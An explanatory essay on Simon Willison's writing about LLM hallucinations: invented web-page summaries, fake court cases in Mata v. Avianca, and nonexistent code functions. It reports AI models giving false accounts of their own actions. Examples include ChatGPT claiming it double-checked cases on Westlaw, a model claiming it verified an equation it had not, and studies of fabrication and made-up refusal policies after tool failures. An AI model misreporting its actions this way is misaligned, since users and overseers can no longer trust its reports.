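# Simon Willison on LLM hallucinations, from Mata v. Avianca to code

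## Who Simon Willison is, and what he means by hallucination

Simon Willison is a British software developer and blogger who has written since early 2023 about the falsehoods that large language models produce. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs. People usually call the things these models make up "hallucinations", and Willison has written at length about three kinds: descriptions of web pages that the chatbot could not open, court cases that never took place, and calls in computer code to functions that don't exist. His use of the word has changed over the years, and his best-known claim on the subject, that hallucinations are the least dangerous mistakes an LLM makes in code, is plausible in one sense of the word and plainly false in another.

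Willison came to the subject as a programmer and an enthusiastic user. He co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites, and later created Datasette, an open source tool for exploring and publishing data. His *About me* page also lists LLM, a command-line tool for working with language models, and a blog he has kept since 2002. In *Catching up on the weird world of LLMs*, the written version of a talk to Python programmers, Willison (2023) said he used the models dozens of times a day, about 60% of the time for writing code. By 2026 he was writing 95% of his code from his phone, according to *An AI state of the union*, a podcast interview from Lenny's Newsletter. He also writes about the models' faults, and by mid-2026 his *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* included cases ranging from a New York Times correction to a chatbot that confirmed a scammer's phone number as genuine.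 He reports that the only money he has taken from LLM vendors is a fee for his time at an OpenAI preview of GPT-5, though several vendors give him early access and free credits.

### How continuing a text produces falsehoods

Willison's 2023 explanation starts with the fact that a model is a file of numbers. The one he showed his audience, Vicuna 7B, took up 4.2 gigabytes on his computer. Given the words "The capital of France is", it returned "Paris". He compared the process to a phone keyboard suggesting the next word, but on a vastly larger scale. The model works in tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or common pieces of words. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A chatbot uses the same process. Its software writes the conversation as a script with parts for a user and an assistant, and the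 model supplies the assistant's next line. As the conversation continues, the software feeds in the whole script again for each reply.

No step in this procedure checks whether the new line is true. In March 2023, a screenshot circulated on Twitter showing Bard, Google's chatbot, listing Gmail among the sources of its training data. Google denied it. In *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, Willison (2023) explained how Bard could give such an answer even if it was false. Once the text contains a heading like "Google's internal data:", a phrase naming Google Search, Gmail and other products is a likely continuation, regardless of what data the engineers used. The model also has no separate mechanism for answering questions about itself. Its training text existed before the model did, so that text could hardly describe the finished product accurately. Willison also had evidence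 against the answer from Google's paper on LaMDA, the model then behind Bard, which described a training set of 1.56 trillion words from public dialogue and public web documents.

Further training affects which continuations the model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters mark responses as satisfactory or not, and developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters liked. This favours answers that satisfy a reader, which may not be true.

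While preparing his talk, Willison came across a clear example of hallucination. He asked Claude 2 how influential a paper titled *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* had been. Claude replied that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published the paper in 2021 to present a model called Gopher. The paper actually came out in May 2022, from a different team. A true answer would also have named a year and a group of researchers in much the same grammar, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that this one was false.

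In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, Willison (2023) gave an early definition of hallucination as when a model keeps "inventing new facts that fit the sentence structure" despite having no basis for them in the underlying data. He advised people who wanted a model to work with specific facts to paste them into the prompt. This did not guarantee accuracy, since he had seen both Bing and Bard add made-up details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

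This describes the chatbots of early 2023, when ChatGPT's users dealt with the model directly, without a search engine. Vendors have since connected their models to search and to tools that run code. In *2025*, his review of that year, Willison (2025) traces another change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model and began the turn to "reasoning" training. This training rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The 2023 account still explains how a model can produce a fluent falsehood, but it is a poor guide to how often current systems will do so.

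### "ChatGPT will lie to you"

On 5 April 2023 Willison tweeted that "We accidentally invented computers that can lie to us" and that nobody could work out how to make them stop. He was mostly trying to be pithy. He had been reading a survey by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, which describes models that flatter a user's stated beliefs or that endorse common misconceptions more readily when the user seems less educated.

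In an argument with Willison on the social network Mastodon, Carl M. Johnson objected that the word "lying" implies an intent to deceive and encourages people to think of the program as a person. Another participant also rejected Willison's word "bug", arguing that developers optimise the systems for believability, so a believable falsehood is the product working as designed. Someone else proposed "bullshit" as more accurate and just as punchy.

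Willison (2023) replied on 7 April in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, conceding nearly all the philosophical points. He agreed that anthropomorphism is bad and that the models are "fancy matrix arithmetic, not entities with intent and opinions". Two weeks earlier he had written that Bard has no motivation either to lie or to tell the truth, so he can hardly have meant "lie" literally.

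Willison wanted to correct two misunderstandings, that ChatGPT can be trusted for facts and that it is a thinking being. He put the first ahead of the second because he believed it was doing more direct harm. Decades of science fiction had taught the public to expect a computer that knows everything and cannot lie, and newcomers with that expectation were certain to be misled. Persuading people that the machine is not sentient could wait, he thought, and would be easier once they had seen its flaws. He wanted the warning about facts to be as short as possible, and contrasted "ChatGPT will lie to you" with a parody of the careful version. In the parody, the speaker withdraws "lie" because it implies intent, tries "hallucinate", withdraws that as too human, and ends up explaining "confabulate", psychiatry's word for filling a gap in one's memory with a falsehood one believes. To explain why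 chatbots make things up, Willison (2023), in *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up*, pointed readers the same day to an Ars Technica article by Benj Edwards that he had helped review.

Willison did not want to frighten anyone off using LLMs. His post on lying lists four tasks he had used them for in the previous few weeks, including reading thermometer temperatures from a video, that would otherwise have taken him too long to bother with. He felt it was unethical not to help other people learn to do the same.

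The argument rests on a guess about how beginners react to each wording. The guess seems fair, but Willison offers no test of it. He also does not discuss a drawback of the word "lie". A liar knows the truth and holds it back, so the word suggests that a user might get the truth by pressing harder or by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. On Willison's own account of Bard, the same process produces both the first answer and the reply when a user asks if it is sure.

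### Whether "hallucination" is any better

The milder word also has critics, who think it misleads by suggesting a malfunction. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, said in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do. They are dream machines", a remark reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023). In his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents guides it, and the result is usually useful. People call it hallucination only when the result is false, though the model has done nothing different. Willison also quoted Mikhail Parakhin, the executive then in charge of Bing, who had made a similar point that February. Parakhin equated hallucination with creativity and said a system that suppressed it would be "super-boring", forever answering that it did not know. He wanted to change the confident tone instead.

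*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, uses the same observation to argue for dropping the word "hallucination". When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, a sense that normally connects him to the world has failed, but ChatGPT has no such connection to fail. The article prefers "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, and applies the label to ChatGPT's true statements too. It also warns that words which credit the program with agency may shift blame away from the people who build and use it, a concern that applies at least as strongly to "lie".

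None of these people disagrees with Willison about the mechanism. If the same process produces true and false sentences, "hallucination" can name a result but not a process. That result is a statement with no basis, and a reader can check for it without knowing how the model works, by looking for the web page or the court case. "Bullshit" covers good answers as well as bad ones, so it works as a general caution but doesn't help readers tell them apart. Karpathy himself allowed for the ordinary use of "hallucination". Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports that he went on to distinguish the model from the assistant, a product like ChatGPT that combines a model with many other components. He said the assistant does have a hallucination problem and developers should fix it.

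### From *Encanto 2* to a narrow definition

A year later Willison had to make a similar distinction himself. In December 2024 the journalist Jason Schreier found a description of a nonexistent sequel to Disney's 2021 film *Encanto* in Google's AI Overview, the LLM-written summary at the top of the search page. The overview gave *Encanto 2: A New Generation* a plot, two directors and a release date of 25 August 2024, and still listed it as "scheduled" four months after that date. Willison repeated the search, got the same text, and traced it to Idea Wiki, a site where fans post imagined sequels. He titled his post "Google search hallucinates Encanto 2".

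Some readers objected that the model had worked as intended, since Google's system finds web pages and gives them to the model to summarise, and it had summarised what it was given. Willison called that fair. He wrote that a classic hallucination comes purely from knowledge partially encoded in the model's weights (the numbers in the file), whereas these false facts came from a real page. But he still faulted the larger system, because it was making untrue statements about the world. People search for non-existent sequels all the time, he argued, so the system ought to allow for pages of fan fiction. He kept the word "hallucination", now in quotation marks, for that system's failure.

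If any untrue statement from an AI product counts as a hallucination, the word covers a summary of a bad source, an outdated figure and an arithmetic mistake. It then no longer refers specifically to the odd behavior that made people want a new word.

Just over two months later, in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) restricted the term to "instances where an LLM invents a completely untrue fact" or, in code, refers to something that does not exist at all. He treated bugs and other mistakes as a separate issue. This is close to what he had written in April 2023, so the *Encanto* usage looks more like a temporary departure than a step in a steady narrowing of the term.

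Others kept using the word without saying what they counted as a hallucination. In April 2025 OpenAI published results for its new model o3 on PersonQA, an internal test of factual questions. o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, against 16% for the older o1. Accuracy also rose, from 47% to 59%, and OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. In the passage that Willison quoted, OpenAI defines the rate only as "how often the model hallucinated", so it is unclear whether a wrong date counts the same as an invented career. Willison doubted that the figure deserved the dozens of headlines it got.

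In September 2025, Willison found that Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT method for checking claims online, shared his complaint about the word "hallucination". Caulfield had argued that it once described a strange and mostly non-human behaviour, making things up from no source at all, but that people had since stretched it to cover every error and imperfect summary until it was nearly worthless. In *Is the LLM response wrong*, Willison (2025) said he had seen the same misuse. Caulfield's example was a photograph said to show a woman named Shirley Slade, which Google's AI mode usually identified correctly but sometimes got wrong. The wrong answers were accurate summaries of misinformation on the web, so by Caulfield's test they were not hallucinations, and neither was the *Encanto 2* error.

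The distinction matters in practice because the two faults need different remedies. Caulfield's wrong answers improved when he asked for the evidence for and against the claim, which sent the system back to look at more sources. An outright invention has no source to weigh, so the user has to check whether the case or function exists. Willison still uses the "hallucinations" tag more loosely than he defines the term. In June 2026 he applied it to a piece on a German ruling that holds Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews, without asking which of those errors were inventions.

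His claim about code holds only for the narrow sense of "hallucination". Suppose an LLM writes a Python program to average a list of prices, and the program calls a function named `statistics.average`. Python has no such function (the real one is `statistics.mean`), so the program stops with an error message. Now suppose the program calls `statistics.median` instead. That function exists, so the program runs and prints the middle price, which may be far from the average. Only the first mistake is a hallucination in Willison's sense. The second is a silent error, and he says the real risk of using LLMs for code is mistakes that the computer does not catch. A reader who counts both as hallucinations will take his title to mean that the second is nearly harmless too, which he denies a few lines later. Even in the narrow sense, an invented function is safe only because it causes an error message,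 and citing an invented court case in a legal brief does not.

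## ChatGPT and the web pages it could not read

A false summary of a web page causes no error message either. In early 2023 ChatGPT could not open links, but people often pasted in a web address, asked what the page contained, and got a fluent answer on the right subject. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, a post from 10 March, gave the example of a Microsoft page whose address showed that it covered the Intel processors Windows 11 supports. When a user asked ChatGPT to list the processors on that page, it generated a list based on the topic in the address.

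### Four articles about Taylor Swift

To show that ChatGPT was guessing, Willison made up four Ars Technica URLs and asked it to summarize each page. None of the pages existed, so any summary had to be invented.

ChatGPT refused the address containing the words "Taylor Swift is secretly a panda", saying the article was "entirely fictional". It also refused one in which Swift discovers a new breed of panda, adding that Ars Technica does not publish fake news and that the user might have clicked on satire. A third address, dated March 2023, had Swift arguing for science education. ChatGPT refused it as an article from the future, although March 2023 had already begun. When Willison changed the year in that address to 2021, ChatGPT gave him a full summary. In the summary, Swift tweeted her support for science education to mark a teachers' conference, and her earlier backing for the 2017 March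 for Science was also mentioned.

The refusals made the illusion stronger. Someone who suspects that ChatGPT invents its summaries will probably try an absurd address, expecting an absurd summary. If ChatGPT refuses, the obvious conclusion is that it looked for the page and found nothing. Willison had set up the test to prove that ChatGPT could not open links, yet after the two panda refusals he had "a moment of doubt" and wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability. The words in the addresses can explain all four replies. A secret panda is implausible whether or not anyone looks for the article, and 2023 fell after September 2021, when the model's training data ended. None of the three refusals mentioned that ChatGPT could not open the page.

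With only one reply per address, Willison could not measure how often ChatGPT invented pages, but a single summary of a missing page proved that it could. When GPT-4 came out, he gave it the 2021 address too. It described an op-ed by Swift herself for Ars Technica, which doesn't match the article about a tweet. For the Microsoft page, GPT-4 replied that it could not access live websites. Willison found no pattern in when it refused and when it invented content.

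Willison suggested that readers who still believed they had seen ChatGPT read a page add some words to its address, make sure the new address leads nowhere, and ask again. A summary of the missing page would show that ChatGPT was inventing content rather than reading pages. But a refusal wouldn't confirm that it had read the original page, as the panda addresses show.

Chat logs suggest that many users expected ChatGPT to read web pages when it could not. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 and had no web access. They screened 11,429 conversations involving Python code and found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something the chatbot could not do. The most common mistake by far, in 221 conversations, was expecting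 it to read from the internet. The chatbot explicitly said it lacked the ability in only about a quarter of those 221, compared with 63% of conversations in which users asked for a picture or other non-text output. Faking a picture in text is harder than faking having read a page.

The mistaken belief about web access also tended to last. If each internet address is treated as one user, which is only roughly accurate, 18% of the users who asked the chatbot to read a page did so again in another conversation. None of those who asked for a picture came back to ask for another. O'Brien and colleagues think that people may correct a belief once they see it fail, but note that disappointed users may have left instead. It is also impossible to tell from the logs what anyone believed, since some users may have been testing the chatbot.

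Two of their conversations show that a chatbot's mistake is easier to notice when it causes an error. In one, a user wanted a program to read a weather dataset at a link, and the chatbot guessed the column names incorrectly. The program stopped with an error, although the chatbot then told the user to check the dataset. In the other, the chatbot listed "key points" from a documentation page but described a different method from the one on the page. No error appeared, so the user could discover the mistake only by opening the link.

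### What a chatbot can report about itself

ChatGPT could give misleading answers about whether it could open links. When Willison pasted in the address of a Google Doc that anyone with the link could view, it correctly replied that it could not access the document, but then asked for the text or "a publicly accessible link". The link was already public, and no other link would have worked. A user who believed the reply would have gone to change the document's sharing settings. Willison wrote that ChatGPT "even lies" about what it can do, and he defended that choice of word four weeks later.

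Bard's statement about Gmail, twelve days after that post, was the same kind of claim by a chatbot about itself, but on a more alarming subject. Willison thought people believed such answers partly because of the word "I", which suggests a speaker with inside knowledge, and he wished chatbots would not use it. ChatGPT could answer fairly detailed questions about GPT-3, an earlier model that people had discussed in public for years. But training text is always older than the model, so ChatGPT's training text held nothing comparable about its own newest model.

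The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard* reported that Blake Lemoine disputed Google's denial, claiming that Bard's training data did include Gmail. Google had fired Lemoine after he leaked company secrets and declared its LaMDA model sentient. Willison gave practical reasons to doubt that Gmail was used. Engineers have to read samples of the training text to filter it, so using Gmail would have meant letting them read customers' private emails. The finished model might also have repeated those emails to strangers. These reasons concern what Google would have wanted, so they make the story unlikely without ruling it out. Bard's answer should not count as evidence for either side.

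Search can fix some of this by giving the model relevant text. When Willison tried the 2021 Taylor Swift web address in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it ran a search, reported that the article was not available, and offered information about Swift from other pages. Bard could consult Google's search index but still gave the Gmail answer. Willison could not tell whether it had skipped the search or misread the results.

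Developers can also put facts about the product into the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noted that Anthropic's prompt gives the model its name and version. It also instructs the model to say that it doesn't know the answer to questions about prices or message limits, and to direct the user to a support page. He then used Anthropic's developer interface, which leaves those instructions out, to ask the same model what it was. It answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but gave no version. He still thought that asking models about themselves was "mostly a bad idea".

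His own practice is less strict, mostly for good reason. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of the descriptions of its tools and got a list of 23. The descriptions were already in the text given to the model, so it only had to copy them. In *claude_code_docs_map.md*, Willison (2025) found that the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instructs it to fetch the current documentation whenever a user asks what it can do. He wanted ChatGPT to do the same, and called it "infuriating" how badly LLM tools answer questions about themselves.

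In April 2026, Willison (2026) cited the knowledge cutoff that ChatGPT's voice mode gave for itself, April 2024, as a sign that it ran on an old model. This case is harder to defend. OpenAI may have put that date in the system prompt, which would make the answer reliable, but Willison didn't say how he knew the date was right.

### Browsing and research tools

ChatGPT got its first browsing feature a few weeks after the March 2023 post. The feature displayed a message when ChatGPT had opened a page, so users no longer had to judge from the summary alone whether it had read the page. In August 2024 Willison marked his post as no longer accurate and changed "can't" to "couldn't" in the title. He warned that other LLM tools might still give the false impression of reading pages.

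A model can misdescribe a page even when it is given the page itself. In *llm-pdf-to-images* (May 2025), Willison tested a small program that turns PDF pages into images for a model to look at. His test file had two blank pages, one white and one black. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, described the white page as a stylised red maple leaf and the black one as the silhouette of a sitting cat.

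Other requests about the same two pages produced stranger results, which Willison posted on the code-sharing site GitHub under his username, simonw (2025). When he asked for a summary of "this document", he got an overview of marketing strategy. The prompt "Describe all figures" produced descriptions of four scientific figures comparing gene expression in dementia patients and healthy people, including significance tests. A request to extract the visible text returned a New Zealand visa application form. As with the Ars Technica addresses, the wording of the request determined what kind of content the model invented. The full GPT-4.1 correctly reported one white image and one black one. Willison concluded that the fault was limited to the mini model, but comparing two models on one file cannot establish that.

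In February 2025 Willison praised OpenAI's deep research, which searches dozens of web pages and writes a report with references. He said that checking those references would catch most hallucinations, but he was more worried about "misinformation by omission". If the searches miss a crucial fact, the report leaves it out, even though every reference may be accurate. A polished report with headings and citations also looks like the work of a trained researcher, so readers are less likely to wonder what is missing.

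By September he was much more positive. Willison (2025) wrote in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* that "Don't use chatbots as search engines" had been great advice for several years but no longer was. GPT-5 could run a search, reason about the results and search again before it answered, and he found it usually did better than he would have in the same time. He always opened the panel that shows how it reached an answer. When he asked for the official name of the University of Cambridge, he saw there that the model had started with the right name and then looked it up, and he followed a link to the university's own site to be sure.

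GPT-5 could still miss information. When Willison asked whether any AI company besides Anthropic had bought and scanned large numbers of books for training data, it found no evidence of this, but he noted that others might be doing it quietly. He called the system industrious but "not entirely trustworthy".

### Claims about actions that never happened

Current models have many more tools than the ChatGPT of 2023, so they can falsely claim to have taken more kinds of action. In a video that spread in 2026, a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, and it gave a finishing time although it had no way to measure one. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a known issue". Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had replaced that voice model. Stronger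 models still make similar false claims. According to Forkast, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes how the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measured the problem under conditions close to Willison's experiments. Testers broke the models' browsing tools and then asked questions that required web browsing. The older o3 model gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 11%. When testers asked about images that they had removed, the rates were 87% and 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, so part of the improvement may be specific to such tests. The gap was smaller in a sample of conversations chosen to represent ordinary use, where an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and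 2.1% of GPT-5's. Those figures cover every kind of deception the monitor looked for, not only false claims about actions.

The software around a model can contribute to the fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models in a program that was supposed to run each tool a model requested and return the result. Some models wrote the request and a final answer in the same response. The program accepted the answer and stopped without running the tool, so the answer reported a result that did not exist. Fabricated tool use appeared in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, depending on the model. One model called its tools in 61% of runs under this program and in 93.5% under a different interface.

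*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of 1,024 tasks in which the model had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. About 14% of responses were dishonest. Some stated a value anyway, and others declined but cited a made-up policy or limitation, much as ChatGPT had done with the Google Doc. When the tool returned the status "error", no responses were dishonest. When it returned "ok" with corrupted, outdated, empty or otherwise useless content, the rate rose as high as 45.3%. Developers can therefore prevent many of these fabrications by making their tools report failures, but tools can report only the failures they detect.

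## Mata v. Avianca and the court cases that followed

A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case gets no error message, but the opposing lawyers may look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers looked up the cited cases two weeks after the filing. Nobody admitted that ChatGPT had written the cases for another ten weeks. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison (2023) pieced the story together from the court documents on 27 May, before the judge had questioned the lawyers.

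Roberto Mata sued Avianca in February 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, gives passengers two years to bring such claims, so Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit as too late. Mata's lawyers could argue that Avianca's bankruptcy filing in May 2020, which halted lawsuits against the company, had also paused the two-year limit.

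Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel quotes Schwartz's prompts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases it had made up.

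Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked it for style but had read none of the cases it cited. One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court, with long quotations that supported Mata's argument exactly.

On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could find neither *Varghese* nor the quotations. Castel searched for the cited cases himself and could not find several. On 11 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions, and he added a ninth the next day. LoDuca responded on 25 April with an affidavit that Schwartz had written, and attached what he called excerpts from an "online database". Willison noticed that the first five attachments were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with the down arrow from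 its interface still visible. On 4 May Castel wrote that six of the cases appeared to be bogus and ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

Schwartz finally named ChatGPT in an affidavit of 25 May, in which he also claimed that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". He attached screenshots of a conversation in which he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case and ChatGPT said yes. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and replied that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. It gave the same assurance about the other cases.

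Willison called this the worst ChatGPT bug. ChatGPT could not double-check anything and had no access to either database, so its reply was another false account of what it had done, like its summaries of pages it had not opened. Part of the reply later came true because Castel attached the fake opinion to his ruling as a warning and, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text. They replaced it with an image a few days later.

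### A mistake or a cover-up

Willison had seen ChatGPT's citations fool many people, and he first leaned towards an innocent explanation, in which the lawyer misunderstood a difficult tool and trusted it again when the court challenged him. But the documents filed in April bothered him. When he tried to make ChatGPT expand the *Varghese* citation into a full description of the case, he found it surprisingly hard to get one without obvious warnings. Asking for "a complete summary" sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes an apology for finding no information. He therefore considered the possibility that the first citations were an honest mistake and the April documents a deliberate attempt to cover it up.

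Willison recognised that his experiment could not settle the matter. He was testing ChatGPT in late May, and OpenAI might have changed it since Schwartz did his research. Schwartz could also have used a prompt that works only some of the time and tried it more than once.

The sanctions opinion of 22 June doesn't quite fit either reading. *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them* (Neumeister, 2023) reported that the firm's lawyer had blamed "carelessness, not bad faith" at a hearing two weeks earlier. Castel disagreed. Schwartz had admitted under questioning that he looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He explained that ChatGPT must have got the case from somewhere, and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the March brief or only before the April affidavit. If he searched before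 the brief, even the first filing was less innocent than in Willison's second reading.

Castel's finding against Schwartz rested largely on conscious avoidance, which means deliberately not confirming something one knows is very probably true. A person who does this can be as culpable as one who knows. By April, Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese*, had read Avianca's reply, and had understood that the court could not find the cases either. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would not have amounted to bad faith. He also did not find that Schwartz knew the opinions were fake when he submitted them, as a planned cover-up would require.

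The lawyers did conceal other things. LoDuca got extra time to respond by telling the court he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that ChatGPT had been his research. The fake *Varghese* opinion also contained warning signs. It begins as a widow's claim over a man's death and becomes a different man's complaint that an overbooked airline refused to let him board. Castel asked Schwartz at the hearing whether they could agree that this was "legal gibberish".

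Castel's opinion also gives reason to doubt that the "double-checking" exchange misled the lawyers. In Willison's account, the lawyers asked ChatGPT about the cases when challenged and believed its answer, as Schwartz's affidavit of 25 May suggested. But on 6 June Schwartz swore that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply had confirmed that ChatGPT answered without regard for the truth. Castel counted the shifting stories as evidence of bad faith and did not decide when the exchange took place. If the later version is true, the reply that infuriated Willison misled nobody in this case, though it could have misled a more trusting user.

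Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and he wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

### Small print and inline warnings

Many people blamed users for such mistakes because every page of ChatGPT carried a footer warning that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison thought anyone who had designed a product knew not to rely on a footer, because users don't read them, and the case suggested that this was true of lawyers too. He also thought the footer badly understated the problem, because it would lead readers to expect occasional errors when ChatGPT could invent a case and then invent evidence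 that the case was real.

The court record partly supports Willison. Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case, and the footer was unlikely to have alerted him. But he also ignored much more specific warnings, including his own failed search and two court orders. Better design might have prevented the March filing, but it seems less likely that it would have prevented the April one.

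Three days after his post on the case, Willison (2023) proposed in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* showing warnings beside ChatGPT's answers, chosen to suit the question. OpenAI had been training ChatGPT to include caveats in its replies, but Willison often found that the same prompt produced a caveat only some of the time. His warnings would come from separate software and look different from the model's text. In one mock-up, a request for court cases about airline bankruptcy triggered a notice that ChatGPT was "very likely to invent realistic cases that do not actually exist". In another, a question about what was trending on Pinterest triggered a reminder that the model had no internet access. He had first written that reminder with "My data", then removed "My" so that it would not seem to come from the model.

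Willison noted that someone would have to write the warnings clearly, and he guessed that there could already be hundreds. Software would also have to decide when to show each one, which would probably take another language model. But developers could add and revise warnings without changing the model.

The programmer Max Woolf soon built a working version. When he asked it about an invented lawsuit called *Max v. Woolf*, it displayed the legal warning, and ChatGPT then described a 2017 plagiarism trial in London. On 27 July Willison saw a similar warning in Anthropic's Claude. He had asked for a summary of a non-existent post on his own blog about abandoning Django, and Claude produced one below the message "Claude can't visit links. Responses may contain hallucination."

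Neither example tests whether people act on such warnings. Claude's notice was also easy to trigger, since software can recognise a web address without understanding the question. Schwartz's request for case law would have been easy to detect too, but a vaguer legal question might not have been.

### Whether the story inoculated anyone

Willison thought stories warned people better than small print did. He suspected that this one would "spread far and wide" and hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals against making similar mistakes". His post already included other reports of fake citations. The law professor Eugene Volokh had passed on a report that a partner at a big firm had received memos with fake citations from at least two junior lawyers. Another lawyer tweeted that two colleagues had faced ChatGPT briefs with fake cases that same week.

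Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called his assumption naive. He had found a database of the same name, kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, that listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month, May 2025. By 3 July the count was 168 (Willison, 2025, *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*). In one of the new cases, a trial judge had issued an order based on fake cases, and an appeals court had to stop it. The count reached 1,228 in April 2026, and in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison (2026) commented that "Lawyers are falling for this really badly". By late November it was 2,334, according to Robert (2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

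These totals overstate the case against Willison's prediction, which was about professionals, because they include many people who represented themselves. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes any case where a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, though Willison had described the database as a list of lawyers caught doing this. He later quoted a finding by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that people without lawyers account for most of the US cases, but in 2026 he again cited the full total as evidence about lawyers.

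Pfefferkorn (2025) separated the two groups in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, using data from October 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2026) did the same the following March. UNC Law Library gives a rough split for June 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives a minimum for how many of the worldwide total in November involved lawyers.

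| Date | Coverage | Lawyers | People without a lawyer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | United States | 114 | 160 | Pfefferkorn |
| March 2026 | United States | 257 | 412 | eDiscovery Today |
| June 2026 | United States | about 40% of 1,058 | about 60% of 1,058 | UNC Law Library |
| November 2026 | Worldwide | more than 800 | most of the 2,000-plus cases | Hicks |

*Mata* did not stop the problem among lawyers. The number of recorded cases more than doubled between October 2025 and March 2026, and lawyers' share of the US cases has stayed near 40%, so their cases have multiplied too.

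The database can't show whether *Mata* reduced the risk. It leaves out lawyers who remembered the case and checked every citation, and nobody knows how many court filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, calculates one documented incident for every 41,000 US cases since January 2023, but most of those cases may have involved no AI at all. Use has certainly grown. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers use AI far more often, the number of fake citations can rise even while each lawyer becomes more careful.

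Detection has also changed. Charlotin started collecting cases only in April 2025. At first he found three or four a month, and later he often received that many in a day, according to a press report reproduced on a blog by Currier. By then other lawyers were helping him, with alerts set for phrases such as "nonexistent cases". Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions then listed were written in 2025. Much of that rise is probably real, but judges who know about the problem are also more likely to look for it and mention it. UNC Law Library points out that the public record includes only people who were caught and whose court reported it. Even the recorded incidents are hard to count. In early June 2026, Lexis had warnings about unverified citations on 889 US decisions and Westlaw had them on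 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058.

The number of cases may have started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. If he is right, better software has contributed more to the decline than lawyers' awareness of *Mata*. He told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

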